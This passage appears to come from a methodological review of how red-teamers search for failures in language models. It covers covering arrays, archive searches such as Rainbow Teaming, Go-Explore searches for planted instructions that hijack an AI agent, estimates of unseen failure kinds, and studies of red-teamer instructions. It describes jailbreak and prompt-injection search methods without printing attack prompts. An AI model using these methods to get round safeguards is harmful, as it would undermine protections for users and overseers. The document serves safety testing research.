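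Planted faults avoid this problem, because the experimenter knows how many there are. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker used 41 faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Tests covering all pairs of settings detected only 53% of the faults, while tests covering all combinations of up to five detected every one. In another case, NIST had results from 36,626 tests of how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, which had exposed 72 failures. Covering all pairs took 702 tests and found 27 of the failures. The 1,342 tests covering all triples found no more, but the 1,818 tests covering all combinations of four found all 72.

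Using its ordinary testing practice, a company ran 438 tests on four software packages for a subway control system and found seven bugs. Graduate students who used covering arrays ran 296 tests on the same packages and found 22 bugs, though they missed one of the original seven. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the students also took two weeks instead of two months. Different people did the testing, so their skill and effort may explain part of the difference.

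### Random and spread-out tests

A designed set should also beat random tests, which also change many of the baseline settings at once. With the ten settings, a random test has a one in four chance of including any given pair of values. Six random tests cover about 82% of the pairs (1 − 0.75^6), or 148 on average, which is more than the eleven one-change tests cover. Eleven random tests cover about 172. Most of the gain over one-change testing therefore comes from changing many settings at once, rather than from careful design.

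Designed tests improve on random ones most in covering the last few combinations. In an example from Kuhn, Lei and Kacker with ten settings of four values each, 151 designed tests cover every three-way combination of values, while random testing needs about 914. But 151 random tests would cover about 91% of those combinations.

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker also compared the two methods on a network simulator with 14 settings and 31,457,280 possible configurations, looking for those that lock up the network. With 28 tests, the designed set found none and random sets found an average of 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the amount of network traffic. With 161 tests, the two methods found about the same number. With 752 tests, the designed set found 14 and random sets averaged between 10 and 13.

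They conclude that the designed tests found some lock-ups that random testing might never have found. Their figures don't support this. They divide 14 by the number of possible configurations and get a rate of less than one in two million, but 14 is only the number of lock-ups found in 752 tests. Random tests locked up the network 1.3% to 1.8% of the time, which suggests that several hundred thousand configurations cause lock-ups. Random sets of the same size averaged 10 to 13 lock-ups, so a random set would also find 14 or more fairly often by luck.

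Another approach is to keep the tests random but spread them out. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes many versions. In a common one, the testing tool generates several random candidates and runs the one furthest from all earlier tests. The reasoning is that failing inputs tend to lie next to each other, so a test close to one that passed will probably pass too.

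Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, compared spread-out tests with random ones on 3,727 altered programs, running nearly ten trillion tests. Spread-out tests were only slightly better than the same number of random ones, and calculating the distances between tests took so long that random testing found failures far sooner. Many earlier papers had reported good results for spread-out tests, but Arcuri and Briand argue that those papers relied on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often.

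The calculation time would matter less in red-teaming, where a person may need several minutes to write an attempt and comparing it with earlier ones takes a fraction of a second. The small gain for a fixed number of tests is more relevant, and suggests that spreading attempts evenly would help red-teamers only slightly more than choosing them at random. It doesn't show how either approach compares with staying near the most successful attempt so far.

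### From settings to free text

A covering array needs a list of settings, which a text input doesn't have. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker show that testers can instead list properties of the input, such as its length, its quotation marks and the number of blanks. Their example is a find-and-replace function whose only inputs are two pieces of text. The seven properties they list make 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover every pair of property values.

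The example also shows that a tester can cover every pair on the list and still miss a fault if the list leaves out a relevant property. It was inspired by a real fault that occurred only when the search text and its replacement were both one character long, but the list has no separate property for the length of the replacement.

If a red-teamer classifies each attempt by strategy, language and topic, with 12 strategies, 10 languages and 8 topics, there are 960 combinations. 120 prompts can cover all 296 pairs, such as one strategy with one language. A tester who changed one property at a time from a favourite starting point would write 28 prompts but cover only 57 pairs, and would probably miss a safeguard failure that occurred only for one strategy in one language.

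However, covering a pair means less here than it does for the ten switches. One prompt has to represent every way of asking about a topic, and because replies vary, a single try can easily miss a weak combination. Deciding what the right response would have been, which software testers call the oracle problem, is also harder than noticing a crash.

### Keeping the best example in every cell

A covering array fixes its tests in advance. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, uses earlier results but still spreads the search over the whole space. It belongs to a family called quality-diversity search, which looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. It works as follows:

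1. Choose the features that should vary and divide the space into cells, one for each combination of feature values. The set of cells is the archive.
2. Put some starting examples into the archive.
3. Pick an example from the archive at random and alter it.
4. Test the altered example and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. If that cell is empty, or the new example scores higher than the one already there, file the new example in the cell. Otherwise discard it.
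6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Each alteration can be small, but the method keeps examples from across the whole space. A new example only has to beat the one already in its cell, whereas in an ordinary local search it has to beat the best found so far. A mediocre example in a neglected part of the space is therefore kept and can lead to better ones. On the rugged landscapes described earlier, this gives the searcher many starting points at once, as random restarts do, while keeping what earlier climbs found.

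*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its most harmless application was a search for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model answered wrongly. Each cell was a combination of topic, length and question word, such as "who" or "when". The program chose a destination cell and then asked a language model to alter a question to fit it, so it did not have to classify the new question afterwards. Another model judged the small model's answer by comparing it with a larger Llama 2 model's answer.

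A question about a river might become a longer question about a composer. If the small model got the new question wrong and the larger model got it right, the new question could replace a weaker one in its new cell. The larger model also makes mistakes, so some of the small model's "failures" may have been correct answers.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared this archive search with one that wrote every question from scratch. The archive search filled 97% of the cells, and the second search filled 90%. The archive search's questions also scored higher on average (0.91 against 0.79) and varied more in wording. The cells that the second search left empty were mostly for short questions. But a cell counted as filled even if the small model answered its question correctly, so 97% is not the share of cells with a known failure.

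Both methods in this comparison aimed at the whole archive, so it shows the value of reusing earlier questions rather than of searching widely. A test with safety prompts comes closer to comparing local and global search. In one version, each new prompt stayed in the same cell as the prompt it came from, which amounts to a separate local search in every cell. A smaller share of archived prompts succeeded than when prompts could move between cells. What worked for one kind of failure therefore helped the search find others.

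### Returning to a promising state

Go-Explore, developed for computer games, also keeps an archive, but its archive holds situations that a program has reached. It picks a situation it has rarely visited, restores it exactly and explores from there. This helps when success takes several steps and a fresh start would usually fail at the first step.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) used Go-Explore to test whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in files and web pages. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. An automatic detector flagged suspicious behaviour, but 70% to 90% of its alarms were false, so the researchers counted an attack as verified only if planted text led directly to a harmful action that succeeded.

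Go-Explore needs a rule for deciding when two situations count as the same. Bhatt and colleagues tried a short description, which recorded only the tools the agent had used, and a long one, which added the details of each tool call, its output and the user's recent messages. The long version was meant to help with refusals, because an agent that refuses uses no tools, and very different requests then look identical in the short description.

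They concluded that the short description was better because it found six verified attacks and more detailed ones found none. This evidence is weak, because all six attacks came from a single 150-second run in which a filter also screened the text. In 90-second runs with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) but no filter, neither the short description nor a more detailed one found a verified attack.

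Over five seeds, the long description produced an average of 4.6 alarms and the short one 1.8. But a single seed produced 16 of the long description's 23 alarms. Without that seed, both descriptions average 1.75. The study's more reliable finding is that luck made more difference than the method did, so a comparison based on one run can easily mislead.

Bhatt and colleagues also gave the search extra points for apparent progress towards a successful attack. When they combined these rewards with the long description, alarms fell from 16 to one and the agent's tool calls fell from 84 to seven. When they tested the rewards alone, alarms rose from two to 18, but none was a verified attack. They think the rewards made the search settle too early in the first case and pursue false alarms in the second.

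Both explanations are plausible, since a search rewarded for alarms will tend to produce alarms. But these tests used only the seed that had produced the exceptional 16, and almost any change would probably have lowered that number. Combining the rewards with the long description and a set of targeted prompts produced no tool calls. The researchers could not say why, and a fault in the set-up seems as likely as a real conflict between the methods.

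Bhatt and colleagues also compared one long search with several short ones, giving each approach 180 seconds in total. One agent with all the improvements found five verified attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler agents with different strategies found two attacks of different types. One of the three found both attacks, so the second type did not come from combining different strategies, although the researchers describe the result as a trade-off between quantity and diversity.

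A table in the study compares Go-Explore with manual red-teaming, random testing and static analysis of code. For those three methods, the researchers used results they considered typical in the literature, and they say they did not run the experiments themselves. The one or two verified attacks listed for manual testing are therefore not evidence that Go-Explore does better than people.

### Coverage at equal budgets

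Newer studies of automated attacks often give each method the same number of tries, which makes their comparisons more useful. *T-MAP* (2026) allowed each iterative method 300 tries per environment. It counted distinct successful sequences of actions as well as filled cells, because one sequence presented in several styles can fill many cells. *Red-Bandit* (2025), by Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, compared two policies for choosing attack styles. The more exploratory policy did worse on five of six target models when only one try counted, but equally well or better on five of six when success on any of ten tries counted.

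That second result fits the theory, but it measures only whether a method succeeds at least once on each request, not how many kinds of failure it finds.

Comparisons published with a competing method need particular care. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far lower success rate for Rainbow Teaming than for its own method, but the two used very different numbers of queries. They also had different aims. Rainbow Teaming is an archive search, designed to fill many cells, while the benchmark measured success on a fixed list of requests.

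### What coverage figures leave out

People choose the cells of an archive, and that choice limits how broad the search can be. The trivia archive had no feature for whether a question contained a false assumption, so it could be 97% full without any such question. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that a set of tests covers, however they were chosen. A red team could use this to find pairs of strategy and language it has neglected, but the method only works for properties the team has recorded.

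A full archive may also contain the same failure many times. If a model confuses the dates of two wars, questions about generals, treaties and films could all fail for that reason and fill cells under three topics. Two questions in the same cell could also fail for unrelated reasons, but the archive would keep only one of them. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises Rainbow Teaming for this limit of one prompt per cell.

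Samvelyan and colleagues found that near-copies spread across cells if nothing prevents it. Their program normally rejected a new prompt worded too much like the one it came from. Without this filter, the share of successful prompts in a safety archive rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording almost doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79. The more repetitive archive would look better if judged only by success and filled cells.

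The filter compares only words, so a program can score well for variety by rewording one trick a hundred times. Comparing embeddings is better, but two requests with different meanings can still succeed because of the same weakness. The best evidence that two failures have different causes is probably that fixing one does not fix the other, but testing this takes much more work than comparing texts.

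Measured coverage also depends on which judge is used. In another test, Rainbow Teaming produced prompts for 100 harmful behaviours. The prompts succeeded for 41 of the behaviours according to one automatic judge, but for only seven according to another.

Spreading trials across more of the space also leaves fewer for each part. An archive with two features of ten values each has 100 cells, so 2,000 trials allow 20 per cell. Adding a third feature with ten values leaves two per cell.

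Whether that is too few depends on how failures arise. Suppose every try in every cell has an independent 2% chance of success. With 1,000 tries, a tester who makes ten in each of 100 cells finds failures in about 18 cells, while one who makes 100 in each of ten cells finds failures in about nine. Spreading out is better in this case. But if a success requires many refinements of the same idea, ten tries may never be enough in any cell, and concentrating works better. One automated session on Crucible succeeded only on its 614th attempt. Archive searches reduce this problem by carrying progress from one cell to another, but only when different failures respond to similar changes.

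### Estimating what remains unseen

A red-team would like to know how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a partial answer during and after the Second World War. Suppose a team has recorded n failures and sorted them into kinds, and f₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is then roughly

f₁ / n

With 60 failures and nine kinds seen only once, the estimate is 9/60, or 15%. If every kind has appeared several times, the estimate is zero.

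If any one of the 60 failures had been found last, it would have been a new kind only if no other failure on the list was of the same kind. This is true of nine of the 60, and that share is a reasonable guide to the chance that the next failure will be a new kind.

The estimate gives the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind, but not how many kinds remain. A 15% chance could come from one fairly common kind that the team missed or from thousands of rare ones. The estimate also doesn't account for harm, so the unseen 15% might include the most serious failures. It is less reliable when the sample is small. A kind that makes up 5% of all failures has a 36% chance of not appearing among the first 20, and the estimate could be zero even when that kind has been missed.

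The reasoning also requires findings to be independent draws from an unchanging source. Local search violates this requirement. A red-teamer who finds one trick and submits 40 variants of it adds 40 to n and nothing to f₁. This lowers the estimate even though the team has learned nothing about the rest of the space. Copying between team members has the same effect. Counting each person's variants of a trick once would help, as would calculating the estimate only from attempts that people chose separately.

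The estimate depends on how the team defines a kind. It is close to 100% if every difference in wording makes a new kind, because almost all findings then appear once, and it soon falls to zero if the categories are very broad. The team can't take the counts from the final MAP-Elites archive, which keeps one example per cell and so would make every filled cell look like a kind seen once. They would need the full log of successful attempts, and even then the result would be distorted because the program targets weak or empty cells.

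Even an accurate estimate describes only what the same search would find next on the same system. In the crowd study by Ganguli and colleagues, no worker asked for harmful programs, so no estimate from their data could have included that kind of failure. Bhatt and colleagues' filtered searches produced up to 27 verified attacks, all of one type, which gives an estimate of zero for new types. Without the filter, the same method found four types with 20 agents and no more than four with 100.

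Fixing the failures also changes the model being tested. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse the prompts from 12 of their archives, then tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive succeeded.

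## Experiments on the instructions given to red-teamers

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise influence where testers search. Organisers may name one risk or leave the choice open, give examples, define what counts as harm, or assign each tester a different part of the space.

### How instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways their instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it specifies the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others concern the exercise, such as the expertise testers need, the actions they must avoid, and what they earn. Some instructions were a single line for a model already trained to attack, while others had more than 500 words. One exercise paid people $38, and another paid experts $2,000.

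Human red-teamers usually get a goal and sometimes a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting data. Automated red-teamers usually get a role to play, often with a statement that no ethical limits apply to them. Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm using instructions that have almost nothing in common. Some reports don't describe the instructions at all.

### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

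Feffer and colleagues then tested whether changing only the instructions would change the results:

1. They took five real sets of instructions written for people. These came from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the British government's AI Security Institute.
2. A small language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each template for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. This made 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets.
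3. The same model followed each set to write 100 attacks, which an existing automated method refined.
4. The attacks went to five open-weight models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 counted as a success.

For loss of autonomy, the general level named that harm, the middle level named the misuse of intellectual property, and the specific level added the example of reproducing a long passage from a particular novel. The table gives the success rate among the 20,812 attempts with usable replies.

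| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate, over attempts |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | General 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions naming very general or very specific risks work better than instructions at the middle level of detail, but the overall differences are only one or two percentage points. The gain from very specific risks comes entirely from psychological harm, where the success rate was 20.7% with very general risks, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with very specific risks. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the instructions became more detailed, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm.

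The pattern also varies between target models. The middle level did worst in seven of the 15 combinations of model and kind of harm, including all five for psychological harm, and best in another five.

One explanation is that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, success on physical harm fell from 13.9% at the general level to about 5% at the other two. A narrow goal may also leave the attacker with fewer things to try. But the levels differed in subject as well as detail. Copying a novel is a very different request from taking over someone's decisions, so the results for autonomy may have little to do with precision.

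The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence, because these features came with the templates. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates had examples, so the comparison is between two templates and three others. Even if those two had been the most successful, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose two templates from five.

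The Meta template, one of two with definitions, also had a 30-word limit on messages and an instruction to avoid clearly offensive wording. Several of the first attacks that the model wrote from it were brief remarks about feeling sad or tired, with no harmful request. The word limit and the wording instruction may have lowered the template's success rate more than the definitions did.

### What the statistical model adds

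To separate the four features, Feffer and colleagues used a generalised linear mixed model, which has roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_detail + b_length + b_examples + b_definitions + u_target + u_harm + u_template

p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The b terms after b₀ are the effects of the four features. The u terms give each target model, kind of harm and template its own starting level, so that a feature doesn't look effective merely because it appeared alongside an easy target.

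The spread of the u terms indicates how much each of these choices matters. A typical difference (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds by 1.31 for the target model, 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the template. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, 20% and 19%. Feffer and colleagues infer that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the choice of model. However, these estimates are very rough because there were only three kinds of harm and five models.

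All four features had statistically significant effects, and length had by far the strongest. The tests probably overstate how certain these effects are, because each set of instructions produced up to 500 attempts that share its quirks, and the model has no u term for the individual set. For length and level of detail, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 45 than to 20,812.

Feffer and colleagues also report that the patterns held with an unnamed frontier model. When they added it as a sixth target, all four effects kept their direction, but 83% of the combined data were the original results. On the frontier model alone, definitions had the clearest effect (p = 0.006), level of detail and examples had barely significant effects (p = 0.047 and 0.049), and length had no significant effect (p = 0.33).

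Adding this better-defended model also made the choice of target far more important. A typical difference between targets now multiplied the odds by about 5.7, up from 1.31. The claim that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the target therefore holds only for models with similar defences.

In a second test, the frontier model both rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks. Length and level of detail again had clear effects. Examples and definitions did not (p = 0.08 and 0.18) until Feffer and colleagues removed the template term from the statistical model because it overlaps with those two features. Without that term, any other difference between the templates could be mistaken for an effect of examples or definitions, so this result is inconclusive.

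### From a language model to people

The attacker in these simulations was always a language model, although the templates were written for people. A person may skim, reinterpret or ignore the instructions, and has knowledge and motives that the instructions don't supply. For example, the way Ganguli and colleagues paid their crowd workers encouraged repetition. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations cannot replace studies with human participants.

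The simulations also measured success rather than coverage. Examples might raise the success rate simply by leading the attacker to repeat one effective pattern. Feffer and colleagues compared a few attacks and saw that different instructions led to different content, but they did not count distinct failures.

An attack could count as a success without targeting the assigned risk. The judge scored whether the reply was harmful and did what the attack asked, and some attacks written for the copyright task asked about illegal drugs instead.

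The advice to publish the instructions with the results is sound even if the exact effects don't carry over to people. If testers find few failures of one kind, readers need to know whether anyone asked them to look for that kind.

### Assigning people to parts of the space

Organisers can also decide in advance where each person will look. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, did this with 225 people, who held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. For each conversation, software generated instructions from up to five settings:

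- the safety rule that the tester should get the model to break
- how aggressive the attack should be
- the kind of ordinary use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

Unlike the software in the slider study, this left each move within the assigned region to the tester.

Weidinger and colleagues spread the attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for a few groups from which they could not recruit enough people. This let them test for interactions, and they found that the model's tendency to produce hate speech or stereotypes depended on particular combinations of race and gender, not just on the separate effect of each. An open-ended exercise could easily miss this, because testers might make very few attempts on some combinations.

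STAR's effect on overall breadth is less clear. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of three sources (STAR, the study by Ganguli and colleagues, and a public event at the DEF CON security conference) and sorted them by meaning into 20 clusters. They concluded that structured instructions gave more control over the topics without making the attacks more clustered. But the three largest clusters contained 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% of those from Ganguli and colleagues and 43% of those from DEF CON.

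STAR was therefore slightly narrower across these themes, which makes sense for an exercise aimed at particular rules. Its advantage was that its largest clusters (gender bias, racism and medical topics) were on topics the organisers had chosen. The three exercises used different models, people and tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of assigning regions.

Weidinger and colleagues also included 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Of these, 426 (13%) fell into a cluster about software and image analysis. The three red-teaming exercises together had only 12 conversations in that cluster, and STAR had none, which may be partly because its testers could not upload files. Assigned regions, like the cells of an archive, leave out whatever nobody listed.

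The number of settings also has a practical limit, because testers have to keep all of them in mind. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five. They also suggest that experts treat their assignments as starting points when strict instructions would stop them from using what they know.

### Do examples widen or narrow a search?

Psychologists and engineers have studied this question in design for decades. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers for ideas for products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a spill-proof coffee cup. They showed some of the designers an existing solution with deliberate flaws, and those designers tended to repeat its features, including the flaws, even when the instructions warned against it. They called this design fixation. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how often it occurs and whether warnings prevent it.

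*The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* (Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly) tested the effects of both examples and warnings on 303 engineering students. The students had ten minutes to sketch ways to keep a growing child from needing a series of bicycles. One group saw no example. The others saw a sketch of an adjustable bicycle, with instructions that ranged from a ban on copying its features to a requirement to copy them.

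In the first part of the experiment, students without an example produced an average of 2.4 ideas each, and 40% of their ideas were not bicycles. Students who saw the example produced about 1.4 ideas each, of which only 12% were not bicycles. The group without an example may have produced more ideas partly because it spent less time drawing, since it described more of its ideas only in words.

Students copied more when told to. Features of the example appeared in 11% of ideas when the instructions gave no guidance, 44% when they encouraged copying and 57% when they required it. Telling students not to copy made no significant difference and did not restore the missing kinds of idea. Ganguli and colleagues gave their crowd workers a list of topics, with an introduction that ended with a request to make up their own. If red-teamers respond as these students did, such a request may do little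 to offset the examples.

Working without examples doesn't guarantee a broad search either. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes research in which new engineers who saw no example tended to stick to their own first idea.

Examples can still improve people's ideas. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel, and ideas that copied more from the examples tended to be better. A single, uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote part of the space in depth instead of moving between parts.

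How examples are presented also matters. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Formulating or Fixating*, gave 182 people 60 moves to find the highest score on a hidden grid of 10,000 squares. (This is a different Chan from the one who led the virtual reality study.) Everyone had access to ten examples, none scoring above 80 out of 100. One group saw them marked on the grid, another saw them in a list, and a third had to open them one at a time from a menu.

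The group with the list did worst, with best scores averaging 90.4, compared with 92.7 for examples on the grid and 93.4 for the menu. Most people in the menu group never opened any further examples, so they were close to a group without examples. When the examples were similar to one another, 34% of searches with the list stayed local for all of the first 30 moves, compared with 18% in each of the other groups. When the examples were diverse, this share did not differ significantly between groups, and average scores were about one point higher.

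These differences are small, and the analysis of local search was exploratory. But red-team instructions often present examples as a list too, and testers have no map on which to place them.

Judging by the evidence from design, examples narrow a search in that each person produces fewer kinds of idea. They can also improve novelty and quality, which fits the higher success rate in Feffer and colleagues' simulations. Shared examples, like published prompts, therefore suit a search for one success. For a team that wants coverage, giving each person a different, uncommon example seems more promising, because each could search one area in depth while the team covered many. No one seems to have tested this with red-teamers. A suitable experiment would randomly assign teams to receive the same examples, a different example for each member, or no examples, then count the distinct failures each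 team found.
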